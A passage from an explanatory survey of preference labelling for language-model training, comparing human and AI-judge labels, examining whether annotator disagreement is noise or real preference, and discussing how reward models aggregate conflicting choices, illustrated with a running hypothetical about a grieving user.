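A preference label is a single bit, about the smallest contribution a person can make to training data and among the easiest for a model to supply. The first large experiments with AI feedback suggested that replacing human labels with AI labels did almost no harm, at least to people's ratings of the finished chatbots.

### Equal scores from different labels

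In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot at Anthropic without any human labels for harmlessness. A model that would help with anything answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, then criticized and revised its answers using 16 written principles. Training on the revisions produced a second model, which wrote pairs of responses to more such prompts. A feedback model picked the better response in each pair according to a randomly drawn principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The researchers trained the reward model on these 182,831 AI choices and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

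Crowdworkers then made more than 18,000 comparisons between versions of this chatbot and others. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged it less harmful than chatbots trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

The evaluation favored the AI labels in one respect, because crowdworkers were told to prefer a reply that explained its objections over one that dodged the question. The people who supplied the older human labels had no such instruction, and Bai and colleagues believe those labels rewarded evasiveness. The chatbot trained on them was therefore judged by a standard its labelers had not been given. AI labels also have the advantage of being easier to update when the standard changes, since a developer can rewrite a principle in minutes but may need weeks to collect new human judgments.

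Researchers at Google compared human and AI preference labels more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained pairs of small models in nearly the same way, but one model's preference labels came from people and the other's from a larger model. Human raters compared each trained model with the starting model.

| | Summaries | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer the chatbot to the starting model, human labels | 73% | 64% |
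| The same, AI labels | 71% | 63% |
| Reward model matches people's choices, human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% |
| The same, AI labels | 74.2% | 67.8% |

When raters compared the two trained models directly, they chose the AI-labeled one 50 percent of the time for summaries and 52 percent for helpful replies, a statistical tie. On a third task, avoiding harm, the AI-labeled model did better, with 88 percent of its responses judged harmless against 76 percent for the human-labeled model. Both trained models wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and raters tend to prefer longer ones. Adjusting for length lowered the summary win rates against the starting model to 59 percent with AI labels and 61 percent with human labels. The two models remained about even, but each lost more than half its lead over the starting model.

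The bottom two rows of the table are less reassuring. For helpful replies, the reward model trained on AI labels contradicted people's choices about a third more often than the one trained on human labels, although the chatbots trained with these reward models tied.

A tie is possible because a win rate averages over many people and prompts. Suppose 100 people ask Marta's question about grief, again split evenly between wanting comfort and wanting plain speech. One chatbot always answers gently and the other always answers bluntly. Each wins 50 comparisons, even though all 100 people have a clear preference and each chatbot ignores what half of them want.

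The raters also hadn't written the posts being summarized, so they could judge only whether a summary seemed faithful. Several summaries from the AI-labeled model ended with "How do I get over this?", a question the original post neither asked nor implied. The human-labeled model also made things up, including an author's age. A blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, so the invented question may be rare. But it gave the post's author a purpose they hadn't expressed, and it would barely change an overall win rate.

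*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives an example of an AI judge's average moving closer to people's while its individual verdicts don't improve. GPT-4 favored longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. In one comparison, people chose a system's summaries 58 percent of the time and GPT-4 chose them 47 percent of the time. Asking GPT-4 to consider concision as well raised its figure to 54 percent, but its agreement with people on individual pairs fell from 70 percent to 67 percent.

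### What three judges reward

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, looked for the reasons for such disagreements. They gathered 27,734 pairs of responses that people had already compared, from two research collections, PRISM and Community Alignment, and from LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models. They removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, because judging those mainly means spotting the right answer. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash then chose between the same responses.

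The models agreed with people on 68 to 70.5 percent of pairs and with one another on about 82 percent. They also tended to choose the second response. Claude did so 61 percent of the time, although the order was random.

A judge model can agree with individual people only 70 percent of the time and still identify the majority view on every pair. This would happen if each person sided with the majority 70 percent of the time, in which case two people would agree with each other only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 288 people who were asked which of two arguments was more persuasive. Two people agreed 56 percent of the time, while a judge model matched the majority 72 percent of the time. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4 agreed with people 85 percent of the time when neither called a tie,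 slightly more often than people agreed with each other.

The agreement rate alone therefore can't show whether models and people value different things. To investigate this, Wedgwood and colleagues used a method that *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced for human preference data. The method turns the two responses in each pair into embeddings, subtracts one from the other, and trains a small network called a sparse autoencoder to rebuild the difference from about four of 32 learned features. A language model then describes how the responses differ in the pairs where a given feature is strongest.

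Eighteen of the 32 descriptions held up when another model checked them against new pairs. Wedgwood and colleagues estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, adjusting for length.

All three models favored responses that focused on concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes, while people favored responses that emphasized flexibility or accepted uncertainty. This reversal is the strongest evidence of a real difference in values, because random mistakes in the human labels would weaken a preference but not reverse it.

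**Emotion.** Both people and models preferred responses that emphasized emotions, empathy or spirituality over ones that framed a situation in terms of personal growth, challenge and resilience. The models' preference was stronger by at least seven percentage points. Noise may explain this difference, since careless choices would make people's preference look weaker than it is.

**Refusals.** Claude was about four points less favorable than people toward responses that fulfilled a potentially sensitive request, while the other two models were about as favorable as people. Claude and GPT-5.1 were both about six points less favorable than people toward responses that fulfilled inappropriate or harmful requests.

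These features account for only part of the judges' choices, and much of what the judges reward hasn't been identified. Wedgwood and colleagues tested how well a judge's choices could be predicted, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. The 32 features scored 0.61 to 0.66, while neural networks trained directly on the judges' choices scored 0.81 to 0.84.

The result on refusals also depends heavily on whose labels the AI labels are compared with. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered a response's win rate on LMArena by 31 points, the strongest preference in that dataset. In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset labeled by hired workers, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing it lowered the win rate by 14 points. An AI judge that rates refusals higher than LMArena's visitors do may still agree with Anthropic's workers. A developer may also have good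 reason to overrule some human votes. Movva and colleagues relabeled the harmful LMArena examples and improved a safety score by 37 percent without reducing general performance.

A similar contrast appears in data analysis, where the voters have a better claim to know what they need. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) let users submit their own data and questions and choose between two complete reports by anonymous models. On 500 of these pairs, people chose the report with more figures 13 percent more often than three judge models did on average, and the longer report 11 percent more often. The judges more often chose reports from models that had made more tool calls, and they stressed validation and numerical consistency in their explanations. Attractive charts may have distracted users from weak statistics, or the judges may have undervalued a report that somebody could present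 at a meeting. We can't tell which from the votes, but a developer who replaced them with the judges' choices would train models to check their work more and put less effort into presentation.

### Self-preference and missing ties

Judge models sometimes favor responses from their own developer's models. GPT-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI response and people didn't, one response fulfilled a harmful request and the other didn't, so attitudes to refusal probably explain some of the gap. The rest could come from a style that OpenAI's models share and that GPT-5.1 rates highly in any model's responses. Whatever the cause, a model trained on these labels learns to sound more like OpenAI's models than it would if trained on the human votes.

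Self-preference is harder to notice when models also do the final evaluation. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposed training reward models on easy comparisons before hard ones. Llama 3.3 labeled the hard pairs, and GPT-4o stood in for human judges in the final evaluation. For one small chatbot, the win rate on helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 86 percent with ordinary RLAIF to 93 percent. Since judge models' ratings match each other more than they match people's, this result could overstate the gain that human judges would find.

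AI labels can also record a preference where people had none. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with people's votes, which could also be a tie or a vote that both responses were bad. GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25 percent of single-turn questions. When both it and the voter picked a winner, they agreed about 68 percent of the time, close to the rate Wedgwood and colleagues found with newer models.

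Bai and colleagues had run into a related problem. When their feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, it gave almost every choice a probability near 0 or 100 percent, and the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent improved the results and made the labels less overconfident, but it couldn't restore the difference between a person who cared a great deal about a choice and one who barely cared.

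### Do Reddit voters want the opposite?

Wedgwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 pairs of comments from two Reddit forums, one for academic questions and one for legal advice, and compared its choices with users' votes. Its choices matched the votes only about 30 percent of the time, well below the 50 percent expected by chance.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) derives 385,000 preference labels from the vote scores of comments in 18 forums. Early comments collect more votes because more people see them, so SHP counts a comment as preferred only if it was posted later than its rival and scored higher. (One line of the dataset's description reverses this order, but its introduction and its definition of the time field support the version given here.) Scores are public, and a high score attracts more votes. The voters are disproportionately male and Western, and almost none of them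 wrote the question. A comment can win because it amused other readers, even if the person who asked, for example someone facing eviction, found its rival more useful.

GPT-5.1 saw none of this context, but missing context can't explain why it matched only 30 percent of the votes. A judge with no relevant information would match about half. A judge that matches fewer has to be responding to something in the comments and tending to choose the side that voters rejected.

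The comments themselves reveal much of what voters like. Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-Large*, a small model with 780 million parameters, was trained on the votes and given only the text of each question and its two comments. It predicted which comment voters preferred 79.6 percent of the time for legal advice and 74.4 percent for academic questions.

GPT-5.1 may really have the opposite taste from Reddit users. Wedgwood and colleagues report that users liked short, informal academic advice, while GPT-5.1 liked it long and formal. On the legal forum, GPT-5.1 favored responses that clarified facts or formal procedures, instead of suggesting lawsuits or surveillance technology, about 16 points more than users did. In a separate analysis of Reddit votes, Movva and colleagues also found that voters rewarded informal language, along with anecdotes and encouragement in place of practical guidance.

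The other possibility is that someone reversed the labels by accident while preparing the data. Agreement of 30 percent is what 70 percent agreement, the rate on the main dataset, would become if every vote were backwards. One of the reported findings is also hard to reconcile with how SHP works. Wedgwood and colleagues say that Reddit users rated automated replies highly when these pointed to outside resources. Such replies usually appear within seconds of a post. If the later comment has to win, an automated reply could almost never be the preferred one. (They used SHP-2, an expanded version, which would have to follow the same rule for this objection to hold.)

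Earlier results also make it seem unlikely that AI labels completely reverse human preferences. *UltraFeedback* (2023) trained a reward model entirely on AI labels and tested it on four sets of human preferences, including SHP. On average, the model beat the open reward models of the time by more than 6 percent, which would be surprising if AI labels tended to favor the responses people rejected in one of the four sets.

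Until someone reruns the comparison, the 30 percent figure is weak evidence that model labels and Reddit votes reflect opposite preferences. If the votes were reversed, GPT-5.1's true agreement would be around 70 percent, a little below the small specialized model's. Reddit votes may be poor training data in any case. The Google researchers dropped SHP because, after they adjusted for length, neither human nor AI labels produced a meaningful improvement.

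### Missing context or different weights?

An AI judge can disagree with a person because it lacks information the person had or because it weighs the same content differently. These problems need different remedies, and the Google reward models help to separate them. One was trained on human labels and the other on AI labels, but both received only the conversation and the two replies. For helpful replies, the model trained on human labels still matched people 8 points more often, so the gap reflects how the AI labeler weighed the text it was given.

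Even the model trained on human labels disagreed with people on 24 percent of the pairs. Hidden context must explain some of those cases, but so must careless labels and the limits of a small model, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The human-trained model's 8-point advantage is also uncertain. Its training labels came from the same pool of workers who supplied the test labels, so part of the advantage may come from fitting the habits of those workers.

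*LLMAdBench* (2026) found a similar gap between models' and people's judgments of chatbot responses that contain advertising. The best of eight judge models without special training matched only about half of the human labels, which allowed for ties. A majority vote of all eight still did worse than a single 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences. The smaller model had no more context than the others, but it had learned from its training what these people cared about.

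Lin and colleagues found that AI labels matched human ones least often on pairs where the human annotators had been unsure, so agreement figures depend on which pairs a researcher keeps. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the AI labeler agreed with people on 78 percent of summaries, counting only pairs where annotators had been confident. That is slightly higher than the 73 to 77 percent agreement between people, but leaving out the less certain pairs makes the comparison favor the model. Low confidence could mean that two summaries were equally good or that the better one depended on the reader, and an AI label doesn't distinguish between these cases.

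Both problems could affect Marta's choice of the blunter reply about grief. Changing the judge's weights would not provide the facts about her father or the months of condolences, but a developer could add those facts to the prompt if she had agreed to share them.

It's less clear which reply the judge's own preferences would favor. A stronger preference for empathy would favor the gentle one. A preference for concreteness might favor the blunt one, which makes a definite prediction, while the gentle one says that everyone grieves at their own pace. Heavy training on AI labels has produced reflexive comfort before. Bai and colleagues found that an over-trained chatbot answered most harmful prompts with "you are valid, valued, and cared for", even when the user had shown no sign of distress.

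A developer could find out which problem applies by running the judge twice, once with Marta's question alone and once with her circumstances included. If its choice changed to the blunt reply, it had lacked context. If it still chose the gentle reply when the prompt included the fact that she was tired of condolences, it would be favoring a different idea of kindness over hers.

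## Is disagreement between annotators error or information?

Suppose ten people compare the two replies to Marta's question about grief, and six choose the gentle one. The other four may have misread a reply, clicked at random, or wanted plain speech. The dataset looks the same in each case, so a developer who lets a model overrule the four could be correcting mistakes or deleting preferences.

### Labels that express no preference

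People sometimes answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question again months later. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference datasets contain many of them. They also describe constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and measurement artifacts, such as ratings of replies the annotator didn't read. A genuine preference should stay the same when the person is asked again later or in different words.

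Their clearest evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which one person scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

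It seems unlikely that anyone has strong, changing feelings about that greeting. But these cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also depended on whether the researchers thought anyone could plausibly care about the content, so greetings were almost certain to count as non-attitudes. They matched cases on the prompt, the reply and the model, but not on the rest of the conversation. The same greeting might please someone opening a chat and irritate someone who has just had to start again.

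A broader figure from the same dataset is less convincing. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56 percent of the similar pairs they rated. Real inconsistency should fall as the prompts become more alike, but in a robustness check on tens of thousands of pairs, the overall rate stayed at 54 to 55 percent whether the prompts were loosely similar or identical. A more likely explanation is that many of these pairs were different replies to the same prompt, and an annotator who scores them differently is expressing a preference.

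Comparing people's ratings of a prompt and a reworded version gives a better test. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by no more than 15 points in 71 percent of cases and by more than 30 in 17 percent. One person rated a request to override a reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. The average rating also fell by 15 points between those two versions, so some people may have read the second, which mentions maximizing power output, as a different request.

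The most striking number in the paper also comes from PluriHarms. Filtering out annotators with high inconsistency flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. "Inconsistency" here doesn't mean giving two answers to one question. For each person *a* and theme *t*, such as self-harm, it compares how much the person's ratings vary across different prompts on that theme with how much they vary across random sets of prompts:

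$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance within a random set of the same size}}$$

Five prompts about privacy might range from harmless to alarming. A person who rates them all at 90 has a ratio of 0, the best possible. A person who rates them at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 has a much higher ratio, but may simply have noticed the differences between the prompts.

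The more consistent annotators, those with lower ratios, rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive. Part of that gap may come from the measure, because someone who rates almost every prompt on a harmful theme near the top of the scale has little room to vary within that theme. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Since keeping either half changed some verdicts, repeating the exercise with random halves would show how many of the changes are due to inconsistency.

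Most annotators also had average ratios below 1, so their ratings within a theme were more alike than random sets of their own ratings. The filtering result shows that harm verdicts depend on whose ratings count, but the people whose ratings the filter removed may still have had preferences.

### Disagreement that persists

The opposing view is that disagreement often reflects real differences in interpretation, which are lost when the annotations are collapsed into a majority label. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) calls this view human label variation, a term it takes from a 2022 paper by Barbara Plank.

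Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, survey more than 110 works in this field. They trace disagreement to the item, the task or the annotator, and separate systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation. Older methods assume that each item *i* has one hidden true label *z_i*. Newer ones predict each person's label directly from the item *x_i*:

$$p(y_{ij} \mid z_i, a_j) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad p(y_{ij} \mid x_i, a_j)$$

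*y_ij* is the label person *j* gave to item *i*. In the first formula, *a_j* describes how reliable the person is, and in the second, how they tend to see things. A developer who uses the first formula has already assumed that disagreement is error. If Marta's group split evenly, the model would have to treat half of them as unreliable, even if each member repeated their own answer a hundred times.

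There is good evidence that some disagreement is systematic. Xu and Jurgens cite studies in which members of a community labeled gang-related language differently from academics, and in which people's political and racial attitudes correlated with how toxic they found a text. But demographic categories don't consistently explain disagreement about sentiment or word similarity, and adding them to a model often improves its predictions only a little. A developer who finds no difference between men and women therefore can't conclude that the remaining disagreement is noise, since even people from the same family, like Marta and her brother, would choose different replies.

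Chen and colleagues looked for patterns in individual annotators instead. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or neither, and explained each judgment. Their agreement was modest, with kappa between 0.31 and 0.41. The researchers turned each label and explanation into an embedding, removed as much of the sentences' content as they could, and trained a classifier to identify the annotator. On new items, the classifier was right 57 percent of the time from a single annotation, compared with 25 percent for guessing. From averages of 50 annotations, it was right 96 percent of the time.

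Annotators who labeled at random would be harder to recognize from their labels, but this classifier could also use their written explanations. One annotator wrote the longest explanations, and another used the first person most. The annotators also chose each label at different rates, which could reflect different readings of the sentences or a habit of answering "neutral" when unsure. The result shows that the annotators had stable habits, but not that they considered any particular label carefully.

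### What does a 39 percent noise rate measure?

Published noise estimates seem to favor model labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the noise at 39 percent in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human-labeled dataset, and at 6 percent in the model-labeled UltraFeedback.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged as noisy |
|---|---|---|
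| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People (Reddit votes) | 47.8% |

These figures are the share of samples flagged by Cleanlab, a software library that looks for mislabeled data. It compares labels with the predictions of a classifier that wasn't trained on those examples, and flags the labels that conflict strongly enough. Pan and colleagues don't name the classifier they used, but with any classifier, the calculation treats agreement with a model as correctness.

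This favors labels from models. GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels from the text alone, so another model with the same text has most of what it needs to predict them. A judge model that always picked the gentle reply to Marta's question would have a noise rate of zero. But if the people who ask it are evenly split between wanting comfort and plain speech, any classifier that leaned toward one reply would conflict with about half of their labels, even if each person had chosen the reply they wanted.

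That can't be the whole explanation, because people also labeled HelpSteer, which has less flagged noise than UltraFeedback. The type of label may matter more. HelpSteer's annotators rated replies on a scale, whereas HH-RLHF and SHP record only which of two replies won. Pan and colleagues' method scores one reply at a time. Their 321,600 HH-RLHF samples are twice the number of comparisons in that dataset's training set, which suggests they labeled every winning reply as good and every losing reply as bad. If so, a decent reply that lost to a better one would look like an error.

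The 47.8 percent figure for SHP is especially hard to accept as an error rate. If that share of its labels were the reverse of people's true preferences, even a perfect predictor of those preferences would match only 52.2 percent of the votes. Stanford NLP's small model did far better than that on the legal and academic forums. It may have learned the voters' biases as well as their considered views, but biases it can predict aren't random noise.

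*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) puts the known noise in HH-RLHF lower, at roughly 20 to 30 percent. It cites earlier work that trained reward models on the dataset and looked for pairs where the models scored the rejected reply higher. This method also counts an annotator's disagreement with a model as a likely mistake.

Pan and colleagues used their noise estimates to set how much data a new training method should ignore. The method tends to drop labels that conflict with those on similar items, so it could discard Marta's choice if most people with similar questions chose comfort. They tested it by reversing labels in three of the datasets and treating the original labels as correct. This shows how well the method handles the reversed labels, but not whether the labels it drops from unaltered data are mistakes.

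### Flipping labels and removing them

Yeh and Li's benchmark, PrefCleanBench, compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data. In the main experiments, they trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on the original and cleaned versions of four datasets. A separate reward model then scored the trained models' answers. The table shows the average scores when either GPT-4o alone or a majority of six reward models flagged the suspect labels.

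| Treatment of suspect labels | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| GPT-4o: flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| GPT-4o: remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| Majority of six: flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Majority of six: remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |

Flipping labels based on GPT-4o's judgments lowered the score on all four datasets. Removing the same pairs instead raised it on three, though only slightly on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. Removing pairs by majority vote raised it on all four.

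These results are difficult to explain if every label is simply right or wrong. Suppose that a share *q* of the suspect labels are wrong, and that a wrong label hurts training as much as a right one helps. The net benefit per suspect pair is then

$$\text{keep: } 1-2q \qquad \text{remove: } 0 \qquad \text{flip: } 2q-1$$

Keeping the suspect labels is best if fewer than half of them are wrong, flipping them is best if more than half are wrong, and removing them always falls in between. GPT-4o's results on HelpSteer2 fit this pattern. Keeping did best and flipping did worst, which suggests that the original labels there were right more often than GPT-4o was. On the other three datasets, removal did best, so many of the suspect pairs were probably poor training examples with either label.

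Yeh and Li reached a similar conclusion by inspecting 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the six reward models had marked as suspect. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no product information. Few people would have a real preference between two generic replies to "Hello", which supports the argument about non-attitudes and means that removing such pairs probably loses little.

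Other suspect pairs may reflect differences in what people want. When GPT-4o and the six reward models disagreed about whether a label was suspect, the two replies were usually similar in quality. A single judge often has to pick one anyway. Researchers use the term "diverging preferences" for pairs on which annotators take opposite sides. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) note in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* that earlier work on these disagreements mostly concerned low-stakes matters such as writing style and refusals. They collected about 900 questions with two defensible answers, including moral dilemmas and matters of taste. Where they had data on people's answers, they generally chose questions on which no answer had more than 70 percent support.

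When Radharapu and colleagues asked five models these questions directly and offered neutrality as an option, the models mostly gave neutral answers. The same models were much more likely to favor one side when they judged two short arguments for opposite answers, even though they could declare a tie. They may have been responding to the better writing rather than the position, since the researchers also found that judges gave weight to reasoning and presentation. Either way, the judge's verdict replaces a split among people with a single winner in a preference dataset.

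PrefCleanBench can't show whether cleaning removed such splits, because both of its outcome measures are models. One is the reward model behind the scores above. The other is GPT-4o, which compared answers from models trained on the cleaned and uncleaned data and was also the single judge that did the cleaning. The two measures sometimes disagree. Models trained on the labels GPT-4o had flipped won or tied between 52 and 63 percent of its comparisons, although their reward scores had fallen.

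Yeh and Li checked GPT-4o against human judgment on 50 examples from HH-RLHF and report high agreement. The check covered the quality of the final answers, and they acknowledge that no ground truth exists for the labels. If both scoring models favored comforting replies, a cleaning method that removed the preferences of everyone who wanted plain speech would look like an improvement.

### How pooled labels flatter judge models

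Researchers often test a judge model by combining several people's ratings into one label, such as the median, and measuring how well the judge agrees with it. They may then compare this agreement with how well the people agreed with one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this comparison favors the judge. The median is steadier, and so easier to match, than the individual ratings that people are measured against.

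Their data came from software engineering and included 400 messages in which programmers described changes to code. Six people rated how well each message explained the reason for the change. On the half of the messages where ratings differed most, GPT-4's agreement with the median was 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement among the six people was only 0.40. But when He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57, and the difference from GPT-4 was no longer statistically significant.

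Selecting items on which people disagreed creates another bias. If a researcher picks items because three people gave conflicting ratings, those three are bound to agree poorly with one another on them, but an outsider could still agree better with each of them. For summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo appeared to beat people by 0.43 on the most contested items. Then He and colleagues put a person in the model's place and selected items on which the other two people disagreed. That person appeared to beat the other two by 0.39 to 0.48, while GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same items was 0.26 to 0.30.

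Across all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the comparable human figure on every criterion, although the difference was not significant for code readability. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better. The statistical problem can arise wherever researchers pool ratings, even though ratings of code may not resemble preferences between replies about grief. The problem affects the earlier finding on persuasive arguments, which compared a judge's agreement with the majority to the agreement between two people.

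In a fairer comparison, models did about as well as people. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies, using 100 texts from each. The three researchers and 13 models classified every text separately under the same written rules. On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed most, agreement among them averaged 0.61, and agreement between them and each model ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 for all but the oldest model. On the other seven, the corresponding figures were 0.28 for the researchers and 0.29 to 0.44 for the models.

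The models also did worse on the texts that people disagreed about. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched the third researcher 89 percent of the time when the other two agreed about a text, but only 66 percent when they disagreed. Random mistakes would be scattered across texts, so much of the disagreement must come from the texts or the rules. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one task, agreement among the three of them rose from 0.27 to 0.64. It probably helped that they had written the new rules and already seen the texts, but most of the newer models improved too, without either advantage.

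In this case the annotators disagreed because the question was unclear, not because they were careless or held different values. Clearer rules are the right fix when a researcher wants to know whether a speech mentions a particular topic. But they can do harm in preference data, where a rule such as "prefer the more compassionate reply" would raise agreement by telling annotators what to prefer.

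Disagreement among models is also a poor guide to disagreement among human annotators when its causes lie outside the text. Models may split over an ambiguous speech because the ambiguity is in the text, but they might all confidently choose the gentle reply to Marta's question.

### Observations that would separate the two

Most preference datasets record one judgment per person per item. Asking the same person twice helps to distinguish a slip from a preference. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. Suppose that people choosing between two replies contradict themselves at that rate because of random slips around a settled view. Two people with the same view would then also disagree 25 percent of the time, and two with opposite views would disagree 75 percent of the time. If a share *s* of all pairs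 of people have the same view, the overall rate is

$$\text{disagreement between people} = 0.25\,s + 0.75\,(1-s)$$

If people disagree with one another 25 percent of the time, slips explain all of the disagreement. If they disagree 40 percent of the time, the two people wanted different things in three pairs out of ten.

Repeating items is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that repeating 5 percent would add $250 to a $5,000 job. But the results can mislead. Marta might want comfort in April and plain speech in June, so her answers could differ even though both were sincere. Someone who misunderstood the instructions the same way both times would appear perfectly reliable.

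Asking annotators for their reasons helps reveal misunderstandings. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each will give consistent answers, and only their explanations will show that they were answering different questions. A reason can also reveal a mistake, as when someone praises a reply for advice that appears only in the other one. Reasons aren't conclusive, since people can invent one for a choice they barely thought about.

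Differences between groups of annotators are informative if they reappear with new people and new items, because random mistakes would not produce the same difference twice. The groups don't have to be demographic. A developer could compare recently bereaved people with everyone else, if annotators had agreed to share that information. Finding no difference would prove little, since the developer might have compared the wrong groups.

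If Marta chose the blunt reply again a week later and explained that she was tired of being told to be gentle with herself, there would be little reason to call her choice label noise, even if every judge model preferred the other reply.

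## What follows for learning human values?

We can infer what someone wants from their choice only if we have a model of how people choose. Marta's choice of the blunt reply would show that she wanted it if people always picked the option they wanted, but it would reveal nothing if they clicked at random. Value learning assumes that people's choices fall somewhere between these extremes. Relabeling creates a problem because this assumption describes people, and the labels now come from a model.

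### Choices as evidence

The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality. People tend to choose what is better for them but sometimes choose badly, and bad choices become rarer as the difference between the options grows:

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

Here *C* is the set of options, *r(c)* is how good option *c* is for the person, and β is how reliably they choose the better options. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use.

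*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the formula to behavior that doesn't look like a choice. The learner has to work out what else the person could have done and what each option would have meant for the machine's behavior. Someone who switches off a robot could have let it continue, so the robot can infer that stopping was better than what it was about to do. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so.

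Marta's caption is a choice in this sense, because she could have written "a dog by a door" but wrote that Otis still waits at six. A learner that reasons like this would infer that the waiting mattered to her. From a model's caption, it would infer what the model's instructions emphasized.

Suppose again that a bereavement group is equally likely to want comfort or plain speech, and that each member's label matches the group's wish 80 percent of the time. After seeing one label for the gentle reply, a learner should raise its probability that the group wants comfort from 50 to 80 percent. Each such label multiplies the odds by four, so five of them should bring the odds to 1,024 to 1, or about 99.9 percent.

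If the five labels instead come from a judge model that always picks the gentle reply, a learner that assumes people made them still assigns a 99.9 percent probability to the group wanting comfort. A learner that accounts for how the judge works stays at 50 percent, because the judge would have produced the same labels whatever the group wanted.

Standard reward-model training, like the first learner, treats consistent labels as a sign of a strong preference, so a judge that never varies looks like a very reliable person with firm views. Jeon and colleagues warn that if a robot's model of the human is wrong, learning from people "might lead to more harm than good", because the robot could infer a worse objective than a designer would have written by hand.

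### How a reward model combines people who disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what a reward model learns when hidden context affects people's choices. They proved that it ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. An option's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the alternatives:

$$\text{Borda}(a) = \text{average over } b \text{ of } P(a \succ b)$$

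Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short version of the proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Raising an option's score always raises its predicted win rate, so the option with the higher actual win rate must have the higher score.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every response. A real reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters, which can cause errors the theorem doesn't cover, so it may not reach the result the theorem describes. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that some simple reward models can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

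An example with three possible replies to Marta's question shows what relabeling does to this rule. Reply A is the gentle one, reply B has one sentence of sympathy followed by the plain answer, and reply C is the blunt one. Sixty percent of people rank them A, B, C. The other forty percent want a plain answer but don't mind some sympathy, so they rank them B, C, A.

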